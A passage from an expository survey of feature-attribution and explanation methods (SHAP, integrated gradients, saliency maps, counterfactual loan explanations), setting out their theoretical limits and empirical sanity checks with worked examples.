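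*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a score that is higher when the highlighted pixels have more effect on the prediction. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. These scores don't settle which baseline is best, because tests of this kind delete pixels and need a baseline to replace them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, integrated gradients is among the best methods when zeros replace the deleted pixels, while plain gradients are among the best when random noise does. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends publishing the baseline with the attributions, since the results from two baselines may not even be correlated.

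### Different models with the same attributions

Even with a fixed baseline, two models can have the same attributions for an input but respond differently when a feature changes. With the baseline still at (0, 0), consider the product x₁x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2. At (1, 1), both models output 1, and each feature has an attribution of 0.5 in both. But if x₁ falls to 0, the product falls to 0 and the average only to 0.5. If a loan required a score of at least 0.4, the applicant would then still qualify under the average but not under the product.

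The product is an example of an interaction, an effect that depends on several features at once. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, use an equivalent formula for the Shapley value that shows what happens to interactions:

φⱼ = Σ f̃_S / |S|, summing over every set S that contains j

f̃_S is the part of the output that the features in S produce only in combination. SHAP splits this part equally among them. The product has a single interaction worth 1, which becomes two halves, and these look exactly like the two separate effects of 0.5 in the average.

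A feature can also have an attribution of zero even when the model depends on it. Suppose f(x) = x, the output being explained is at x = 0, and the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1. By completeness, the attribution is the output at 0 minus the average output over the baseline, which is 0 − 0 = 0. But the slope is 1, so any change in x changes the output. This model therefore has none of the three kinds of insensitivity to a feature that Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish in *Null importance*: insensitivity everywhere, insensitivity throughout some region around the input, or only a slope of zero at the input itself.

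Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this mistake in medicine. In a study of cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure.

In a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is its slope multiplied by the difference between its value and the baseline average. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, stress that SHAP therefore mixes the strength of a feature's effect with how unusual its value is. An applicant with an average income gets a SHAP value of zero for income, however much weight the model gives to income. Dividing the SHAP value by the difference from the average better reflects the strength of the effect. In a linear model, this recovers the slope exactly, except at the average itself, where the difference is zero.

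In a curved model, even the sign of a SHAP value can depend on the baseline. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example x₁ − x₂² with x₂ = 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the baseline, x₂² averages 13 and the SHAP value of x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If the range is 2 to 8, x₂² averages 28 and the SHAP value is +12. The slope at x₂ = 4 is −8 in both cases, so raising x₂ lowers the score even when its SHAP value is positive.

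### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues asked how much anyone can learn from an attribution about the model's behaviour near the input. They framed this as a hypothesis test. Someone sees the attributions and must choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves when one feature moves by up to δ in either direction, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". The first description is the null hypothesis, and a test is any rule that turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting it.

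Specificity is the probability that the test correctly keeps the null hypothesis, for whichever model of the first kind gives the worst result. Sensitivity is the probability that the test correctly rejects it, again for the worst model of the second kind. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, and every other way of guessing blindly also gives two scores that add up to 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear attribution method,

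specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no test that uses only the attributions can beat blind guessing on these worst-case scores.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to behave in either of the two ways inside that range and to continue in straight pieces outside it. ReLU neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption because they compute functions made of straight pieces. The proof covers the usual version of SHAP but not the conditional one.

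The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution but behave differently near the input. In a one-feature example, the input is 0, δ is 0.2, and the baseline is distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. Between −0.2 and 0.2, model A outputs x and model B outputs −x. Below −0.2, each model stays constant at its value at −0.2. Above 0.2, each continues from its value at 0.2 in a straight line, with the same slope β for both.

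Each model's average output over the baseline is 0.16β. Both models output 0 at the input, so by completeness both get an attribution of −0.16β. If β is −6.25, both get +1, although A rises near the input and B falls. If β is +6.25, both get −1. The attribution depends entirely on β, which belongs to a part of the model that the question was not about.

Any test uses the same number for A and B, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, r, for both. Its specificity is then at most 1 − r and its sensitivity at most r, which gives the inequality. For models with more features, the proof uses one function per feature, and linearity keeps their attributions separate.

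This argument does not apply to plain gradients, because they depend only on the model's behaviour right next to the input. The gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, whatever the value of β. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, a gradient can distinguish a model that responds to a feature from one that barely responds, while SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably do this. How small the change must be depends on the model, and the gradient does not indicate the limit. For the cubic discussed under LIME, for example, the gradient has the wrong sign for a large change.

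### Evidence from typical and trained models

The theorem is a worst-case result and may not describe the models people use, since training might rarely produce anything like A and B. Limiting how steep a model can be does not help, because both models get an attribution of zero when β = 0. But someone who already knew that a model was linear could learn a good deal from its attributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance in a very simple class of models. One example is f(x) = ax² − x, explained at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose that, over the baseline, x averages zero and x² averages m, where m is between ½ and 1. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above ½. The attribution is a(1 − m) − 1, which is positive only when a is above 1/(1 − m), a number greater than 2. The two signs therefore disagree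 for at least 28% of models. Always guessing that the output falls as x increases, without looking at the attribution, would be wrong for 31%, so the attribution adds very little.

They then ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables, covering wines, credit approvals, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three were sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained the outputs for 20 test examples. One task was to say whether increasing a feature would give a higher output than decreasing it, and the other was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the right answers by moving one feature at a time to 20 values within 10% of its range on either side.

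SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular tasks but failed on others. On the images, every method was close to random guessing. The baseline affected integrated gradients here too, with generally worse results when it set all features to zero than when it set them all to their minimum.

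These results are good evidence against using SHAP or integrated gradients to predict the effect of a small change, at least for small networks like these. They are weaker evidence about images, because the correct answers were for single pixels while the SHAP software blocked out groups of pixels, and few people would ask what happens when one pixel gets slightly brighter. Because the tasks involved only small changes to one feature, they also favoured gradients and LIME.

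Later researchers have tested related questions without repeating the experiment. Ragodos and colleagues simulated data from linear formulas, trained models on them, and checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the true effects. The explanations often got even the direction of an effect wrong, and they became less accurate as the number of features grew. The researchers were testing what explanations reveal about the data, so errors in the trained models also affected the results. This matters in practice because 42% of the 150 business research papers they examined had used SHAP or LIME to draw conclusions about data.

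*φ-Table* (2025) reports a test in which the response function was known and the SHAP values were exact. Many of the features with the largest SHAP values had no clear positive or negative effect.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) examines refusals by lending models. For one applicant, the four features with the largest SHAP values included age and credit utilisation. For each of the four, the applicant either could not change it or could not reverse the refusal by changing it alone. Changing monthly income or whether the applicant had several credit lines could have reversed the refusal, but neither feature was in the top four.

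### What a baseline or a curve of SHAP values can answer

Defenders of SHAP can reply that an attribution explains why an output differs from a comparison value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the usual question as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" On this view, the zero attribution for f(x) = x is correct, because the output equals the average and there is no difference to explain. The same paper warns that the average may be an odd comparison, since there may be no possible case with that output. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing comparison cases that suit the question, such as essays that got an A− when explaining why an essay got a B+.

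However, stating the contrast does not help distinguish x₁x₂ from (x₁ + x₂)/2, because those models had the same baseline and the same gap to explain.

Enouen and Liu object to the tests. In their view, a SHAP value gives the height of a curve at one point, so it shouldn't be expected to give the slope. But a full curve of SHAP values, computed by varying one feature while the others stay fixed, can answer all the questions that Bilodeau and colleagues posed. In a model without interactions, this curve has exactly the same shape as the model's response to the feature. The correction seems fair, but a refused applicant usually gets one explanation and no curve, and anyone who could compute the curve could also have queried the model directly.

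Enouen and Liu see interactions between features as the real weakness of SHAP. To check for them, they suggest training an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds the results. If it can match the complex model, SHAP values are generally trustworthy on those data. They use conditional SHAP, so correlated features can also cause trouble. On bicycle rentals, the additive model left 17.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 6.6% for a neural network. Adding 20 interactions of up to three features closed the gap. On photographs of 200 bird species, the additive model identified 33% correctly, compared with 65% for an ordinary network.

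A large gap between the additive model and the complex model is a clear warning, but a small gap in accuracy is less conclusive because two equally accurate models can still make different predictions for individual cases. A better test is whether the additive model reproduces the complex model's predictions, which Enouen and Liu also suggest checking.

### Asking the model directly

The most practical reply is to define the question and query the model until it is answered. Suppose someone wants to know whether moving a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01, and the model's slope never exceeds 1. If the output does change that much, it must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of that range. Each random query in the range has at least a one in five chance of finding a difference, so the chance that 20 queries all miss it is at most about 1%.

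The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, and a model with the same limit on its slope, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to detect a change of this size over 90% of the time. That may be practical for a fast model, but it is still a lot of computation for one explanation.

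Cheon and colleagues apply the same idea to refused loans. Their responsiveness score for a feature is the share of feasible changes to that feature alone that would reverse the decision. In their example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three existing loans and no guarantor. Having two loans or none would reverse the decision, but having one would not, so the score for loans is ⅔. Finding a guarantor would always reverse it, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it. The scores are easy to interpret if the list of feasible changes is correct. Even if every score is zero, the applicant may still succeed by changing two features at once.

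### When SHAP values support intuitive readings

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) works out conditions under which the natural reading of a SHAP value is correct. In a hypothetical example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. The doctor may assume that similar patients have similar values. If a plot shows the values for age rising to zero at 53, the doctor may also conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that risk generally increases with age.

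The assumption about similar patients requires local stability. Within a region U around the patient, no SHAP value may differ from the patient's own by more than a stated tolerance:

|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x₀)| ≤ εⱼ for every x in U and every feature j

This condition fails badly in one of the paper's examples, where the 50 patients most similar to the one in question include people of nearly the same age whose SHAP values for age have opposite signs. If the condition holds, the region contains a share of the population, and the tolerances are small enough, then the SHAP values, together with the region and tolerances, pass the formal test of informativeness that Günther and colleagues proposed in 2025.

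The conclusions about ageing also require the model to be additive. In an additive model, the SHAP value for age depends only on age, so the plot has the same shape as the model's response to age. In other models, changing age can also change the SHAP values of other features. The paper includes a patient for whom the plotted values rise with age, although the model's prediction falls when only age increases. A likely reason is that the effects of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, vary with age.

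This condition separates the two models that had equal attributions at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the SHAP value of x₁ is x₁/2 for the average and x₁x₂/2 for the product. The first depends only on x₁, while the second also depends on x₂. Readers can detect this difference by comparing explanations for several inputs near (1, 1), but not from the explanation at (1, 1) alone.

Few useful models are exactly additive, so Günther and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They measure how much the SHAP value of feature j varies among cases in the region that share the same value of j. If the average variance is at most ε for each of d features, some additive model matches the real one with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. With ten features whose SHAP values typically vary by 0.02, ε is 0.0004 and the mean squared error can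 be as high as 0.04. That corresponds to a typical error of 0.2, which is almost as large as the patient's value for age.

The model needs to be stable as well as additive. If an additive model's curve for age jumped up and down from one year to the next, the value at 43 would be a poor guide to the value at 44.

The paper's explanation card, a document that accompanies the explanation, also includes a direct check. For each of the 50 most similar patients, the provider varies age alone and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as dotted lines around the plot. The doctor can read the plot as an approximate account of what the model does with age for patients like this one if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart. The doctor still has to trust whoever produced the card, since a dishonest provider can manipulate attributions.

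## Image saliency: highlighted pixels that may not reflect what the model learned

A saliency map is an attribution for a photograph that gives every pixel a number and shows the numbers as a heat map. Some methods produce these maps by tracing the outlines in the photograph, which requires no information about what the network learned. The resulting explanation can still look right, for example when a network labels a photograph "gazelle" and the bright pixels cover the animal.

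### Gradient maps and saturation

The simplest map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. For an image x and a class c, the network computes a score S_c(x). One backward pass through the network, the procedure that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the slope of this score for every pixel value. A colour pixel has three values, so the map keeps the steepest slope and ignores its sign:

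M(pixel) = max over the three colours of |∂S_c/∂x(pixel, colour)|

In a saliency map, a pixel is bright if a tiny change in its colour would change the model's score a lot. These maps contain some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with a network trained only on image labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

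A gradient can be zero for an input that contributed to the output. For example, f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, which researchers call saturation. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, although raising x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. The zero correctly describes the effect of a tiny change, but it would mislead someone who wants to know where the output of 1 came from. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x an attribution of 1.

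### What SmoothGrad averages

Gradient maps also tend to have bright pixels scattered across the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the gradient fluctuates too quickly to be meaningful at a single point. When they changed a photograph too slightly for people to notice, the gradient at one pixel changed sharply, even though the network still classified the photograph correctly.

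The function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) behaves in the same way. It never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), where the noise has standard deviation σ

For this function, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 brings the average slope to almost exactly 1. But SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. With f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2 and σ = 0.4, only 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below 1, so the average slope is 0.006.

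The user has to choose σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood, much like the kernel width in LIME. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and found little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by eye, preferring maps whose highlights stayed on the object. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might faithfully reflect what the network does, so a tidier map is more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. Noise can also push pixels outside the range of values possible in a real image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports a probability of up to 12.6% for this in a simple experiment and attributes part of the remaining speckle to these out-of-range values.

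### Randomising the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether maps would change if the network had learned nothing. It covered gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and several other methods. Guided Backprop discards negative values during the backward pass, which gives sharp, attractive maps. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer and gives a coarse map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these two maps together.

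The weight test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back toward the input. It compared the saliency maps at each stage with the originals. The paper also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

When a network's weights were randomized in stages, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, even when every weight was random. Results were mixed for integrated gradients and for gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. In their maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, a viewer could still see the bird's shape after several stages. But the signs of the attributions, which mark evidence for or against "junco", were scrambled almost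 at once, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero.

For the label test, the researchers trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, while Guided Backprop still marked most of a digit as positive evidence.

Adebayo and colleagues used a tiny network to show how a saliency map can trace edges without learning. The network slides one 3×3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions where the result was positive. In a patch of plain sky, the results at neighbouring positions are all positive or all negative, so the gradient is the same from one pixel to the next. At an edge, only some of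 them are positive, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map, whether the filter is random or trained.

### Shifting every input by a constant

A map should also stay the same when nothing about the model's behaviour has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits in which black pixels had the value 0 and white pixels 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that cancelled the shift by adjusting the constants in its first layer:

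b₂ = b₁ − w·m

Here w holds a unit's weights, b₁ and b₂ are its old and new constants, and m is the shift, in this case −1 for every pixel. The two networks give identical outputs for every digit, and both are 98.3% accurate.

Gradient and Guided Backprop maps were the same for both networks, but gradient × input maps differed. If the gradient at a white pixel is 2, the pixel's score is 2 × 1 = 2 in the first coding and 2 × 0 = 0 in the second. A black pixel with the same gradient scores 0 in the first and −2 in the second. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score back through the network, also gave different maps. Integrated gradients gave the same map when the baseline was a black image but different maps when it was all zeros, because all zeros is a black image in the first coding and a white image in the second.

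Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat, limiting it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The network's outputs were again unchanged, but a cat appeared in the maps from gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline. Shifting the baseline along with the images fixes this for integrated gradients, because (x + m) − (b + m) = x − b, but whoever computes the map must know how the images were changed before they reached the network.

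| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes | Same map |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes | Not tested |
| Guided Backprop | Same map | Digit still highlighted | Same map |
| Gradient × input | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays | Depends on baseline |

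A good method would change in the middle two columns and stay the same in the last. Only the plain gradient did this in every test, but it still has saturation and speckle problems.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Many of the test images contain only the labeled object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a map might highlight the object for a trained network because the object is the evidence, and for a random network because there is nothing else to highlight. They designed tasks without this problem. In one, a network saw two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. In another, a network had to say whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and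 its Guided Backprop maps again differed from a random network's.

These results come mainly from example maps, but they show that Guided Backprop can depend on what a network has learned. They are less reassuring for someone with an ordinary photograph of a single object, because maps from trained and random networks may look alike and the viewer has only one of the two.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the weight test's scoring favours noisy methods, such as plain gradients. The test gives higher scores to methods whose maps change more, so a method that returned pure random noise would score almost perfectly. They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above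 them cannot either, so the lake should stay dark in the map.

Binder and colleagues developed these objections to explain why the weight test gave different results from another test they had run. That test covers the highest-ranked regions with a blurred copy of the image and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided Backprop did substantially better on it than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, almost reversing the result of the weight test. However, partly blurred photographs are also unlike the training images, so this ranking isn't decisive. The argument about lower layers also cannot explain why Guided Backprop maps stayed the same when the whole network was random.

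Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that multiplying by the input, as some saliency methods do, carries the image's structure into the map regardless of the model's weights. They also found that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

Researchers still use the weight test in 2026, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among several, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out a common measure of image similarity because of the criticism from Binder and colleagues. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. After complete randomisation, the brightest tenth of one type of map overlapped with that of the original by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, although the maps' cosine similarity of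 0.963 suggested that almost nothing had changed. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and fairly even. Two unrelated maps with values spread uniformly between 0.5 and 1 would score about 0.96.

In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of networks that detect crop diseases, SmoothGrad partly failed the weight test on 40 photographs of apple plants. When only the final classifying layer was randomised, its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. When the whole network was randomised, the correlations were 0.26 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for Grad-CAM. This suggests that the SmoothGrad maps depended mostly on the lower layers, which detect simple shapes and textures, and much less on the layer that chooses between diseases.

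### Masks fitted to one photograph

Another approach is to search for the part of a photograph that a prediction depends on. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel u a mask value m(u) between 0, which deletes the pixel, and 1, which keeps it. They then look for the mask that minimises

λ · Σ (1 − m(u)) + f_c(x altered by m)

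The first term penalizes deleting pixels, and the second is the network's score for the class. The best mask therefore deletes as little as possible while lowering the score a lot. "Deleting" can mean blurring the pixels or replacing them with noise or a constant colour. A variant of the method searches for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high.

Such a mask can overfit when it is fitted to a single photograph. In a photograph of a cup, the search added delicate swirls along the rim, and the network stopped recognising the cup. In a photograph of a pole, it left the pole unchanged and added sharp marks to the sky. The score fell in both cases, so the masks correctly describe how the network responds to the altered images. But the training images probably contained nothing like those swirls, so the swirls are poor evidence of why the network recognised the cup in the original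 photograph.

Fong and Vedaldi made such tricks harder by randomly shifting the mask a few pixels at each step, so that its effect could not depend on exact positions, and by penalising abrupt changes within it. They also fitted a coarse 28×28 mask and enlarged it to cover the image, which cut the number of adjustable values from 50,176 to 784. To check the results, they simplified the masks into plain shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs using blur, noise and a constant colour. Scores fell quickly with all three, although the search had used only blur. A mask that depended on some quirk of blurring should have failed with noise and a constant colour, so this check resembles testing a LIME explanation on fresh copies.

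The user still has to choose λ. Sarpong and Commey describe a later version that avoids this by fixing the mask's area in advance, though someone then has to choose the area.

A mask that looks wrong can also reflect what the model learned. In a photograph that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When Fong and Vedaldi altered the two regions by hand, removing the spoon lowered the label's score more than removing the jar. The training photographs of chocolate sauce seemed to contain more spoons than jars, so the mask was probably right, and the model had learned to associate spoons with the label.

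### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a network confident. Their algorithm repeatedly removes the pixels that matter least to the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, they kept 5% of each image's pixels (about 51 of 1,024) and blanked out the rest. One network classified 92.48% of these reduced images correctly, compared with 92.52% of the full images. Four people classified a sample of the reduced images with an average accuracy of 19.2%.

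The researchers call this overinterpretation: the network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. The near-equal accuracy is less surprising because the algorithm chose the pixels to preserve that network's own prediction. When a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, classified the first network's reduced images, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. The reduced images also look nothing like the training photographs, so a network's confident prediction from 51 dots on a blank background does not show that those dots decided its answer for the full picture.

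To test whether the dots carry real information, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the dots alone. These networks classified new images, also reduced to dots, with 92.49% accuracy, compared with 50.25% for networks trained and tested on randomly chosen pixels. The team concluded that the dots contain real statistical patterns in the dataset, which a network can use without learning what a bird or a truck looks like.

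This is good evidence that very few pixels can be enough, but the positions of the kept pixels may reveal the original network's answer. That network selected them after processing each whole image, including the test images, so a new network could learn to infer the answer from their positions. Retraining also cannot show which pixels the original network used on full photographs.

Other results do point to a fault in the models. The network needed fewer pixels to reach the same confidence on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, although it was less confident about the misclassified images to begin with. When the researchers trained and tested a network with a random fifth of the pixels missing, it needed larger sets of pixels. It was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images (91.0% versus 92.5%) but more accurate on images with blur, noise and other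 damage (75.5% versus 69.4%). This suggests that the ordinary network relied too much on fragile details.

The explanation method can also introduce artifacts. For one network, the selected pixels were concentrated along the bottom edge of the images only because of how the algorithm broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. A second algorithm chose different pixels that were also sufficient to keep the network confident. It would therefore be wrong to read the first algorithm's map as showing which parts of the images the network relies on, even though every set of pixels in it passed the same test.

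Carter and colleagues warn against preferring methods whose maps look sensible. In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels that were enough for the model to reach 90% confidence lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. A method designed to highlight the food would have hidden the role of these background pixels.

### Chest X-rays and expert markings

In medicine, researchers often test saliency maps by comparing them with regions that experts have marked. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) does this for 11 networks and five explanation methods. One of its datasets contains 12,047 chest X-rays, some showing a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. If the expert's marking covers 700 pixels, for example, the main score is the share of the map's 700 highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the marking.

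The networks diagnosed pneumothorax fairly well. Their AUC, the probability of ranking a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was between 0.77 and 0.87. But the maps scored only 0.009 to 0.033. An average marking covers 1.4% of the image, so choosing pixels at random would score about 0.014 on X-rays that have a marking. Larger networks did not reliably do better.

The test was hard because the target was very small. In the ResNet networks, for example, Grad-CAM starts from a 7×7 grid, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels of the X-ray, while the average marking covers 709. The maps scored higher where the markings were larger, but random pixels did too. On X-rays of patients with COVID-19, the maps scored between 0.20 and 0.38, compared with about 0.18 for random pixels. On photographs of cats and dogs, they scored between 0.29 and 0.46, compared with about 0.30 for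 random pixels.

Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the marked regions, but the scores would also be low if the networks used the right regions and the maps failed to show it. Agreement with experts measures plausibility, because the markings show the evidence a doctor would use, which may differ from what the network uses. For example, a network might detect a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the tube and could score close to zero, while a program that ignored the network and coloured in the lungs would score higher.

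A high score would also leave much unexplained. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, notes that highlighting a region of a medical image does not tell a doctor what in that region the model used, which could be the edge of the collapsed lung or a difference in brightness unrelated to disease.

Blurring the tube and running the network again would test whether the network relies on it, but altering the X-ray might change the network's output for other reasons. A better test would use real X-rays to compare how often the network detects a collapsed lung in patients with and without a tube. If it misses most collapsed lungs in patients without a tube, the map correctly highlighted the tube, despite its low score against the experts' markings.

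## A refused loan: what a counterfactual explanation leaves out

A counterfactual explanation describes one nearby input that would have received a different decision, such as the same loan application with more money in the account, rather than ranking pixels or features. Anyone who can run the model can check this. But an applicant who acts on the explanation usually needs to know about other inputs too, because more than their bank balance will have changed by the time they reapply.

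### Finding the nearest approved application

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the model f fixed and look for the input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, y′ is the desired score, and d is the distance between the two applications. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises changing the application. When λ is small, the best x′ differs little from x and its score falls short of y′, so the search repeats with larger values of λ until the score is close enough.

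For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation of feature j, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Dividing by it gives less weight to changes in features on which people differ a lot.

Several counterfactuals can be valid at once. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income plus twice their account balance is at least $78,000. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 would qualify with a balance of $14,000, with an income of $70,000, or with an income of $60,000 and a balance of $9,000. A search for the closest counterfactual divides each change by the typical deviation of that feature. If incomes typically deviate by $15,000 and balances by $10,000, the higher balance is at a distance of 1 and the higher income at 1.33, so the search returns the higher balance. If balances typically deviate by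 only $3,000, the higher balance is at a distance of 3.33 and the search returns the higher income. The applicant gets different advice about the same model because other customers' balances vary less.

The formula for distance also matters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and race. They then looked for changes to these inputs that would give each student an exactly average prediction. The table shows the results for a white student with a GPA of 3.1 and an LSAT of 39, whose predicted grades were slightly above average.

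| Distance | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, unscaled | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| Squared differences, scaled | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| Absolute differences, scaled | 3.1 | 34.0 |

Without scaling, a change of one GPA point counts the same as a change of one exam point, although GPAs cover a much narrower range. For another student, the unscaled distance produced a counterfactual with a GPA of −1.6. Using absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter.

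### What counterfactuals do well

Even this small network had 941 weights, and a student would have learned nothing from a list of them. A student can easily understand that an exam score of 34 would have produced an average prediction, and a company can publish such a statement without revealing how its model works. Günther and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's outputs because it varies many candidate inputs and keeps the best ones.

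Unlike most attributions, counterfactuals also suggest something to do. They can help people find mistakes in their records. For example, an applicant who earns $65,000 and learns that an income of $60,000 would have been enough knows that the bank has the wrong figure.

Counterfactual explanations can also reveal discrimination, but they cannot rule it out. For black students in the law school experiment, the nearest counterfactuals included a change of race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, so a reader who saw only those might have wrongly concluded that race was irrelevant to the network.

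Wachter and colleagues chose to treat features as if they could change independently. They argue that a company would find it extremely hard to build an accurate causal model of how, say, age, weight and number of pregnancies affect one another, and to explain it to the public. This defence is reasonable, but the method still leaves the applicant to work out what happens when one change causes another.

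### What an applicant assumes

Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She reasons that if she increases her income to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and have the money at 34.

The counterfactual describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. The applicant will not match that description when she reapplies, because her age and income will have changed along with her balance. Her plan therefore depends on assumptions about how the model treats other applications. The table lists three such assumptions, each with an invented rule that would make it false.

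| Assumption | What the applicant expects | A rule that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A balance above $14,000 also works | Approve only balances from $14,000 to $18,000 |
| Stability of the counterfactual | $14,000 still works at age 34 | Require $14,000 up to age 33 and $20,000 from age 34 |
| Stability around the input | Someone similar with an income of $49,000 could also succeed by saving $10,000 more | Require $14,000 at incomes of $50,000 or more, and $30,000 below that |

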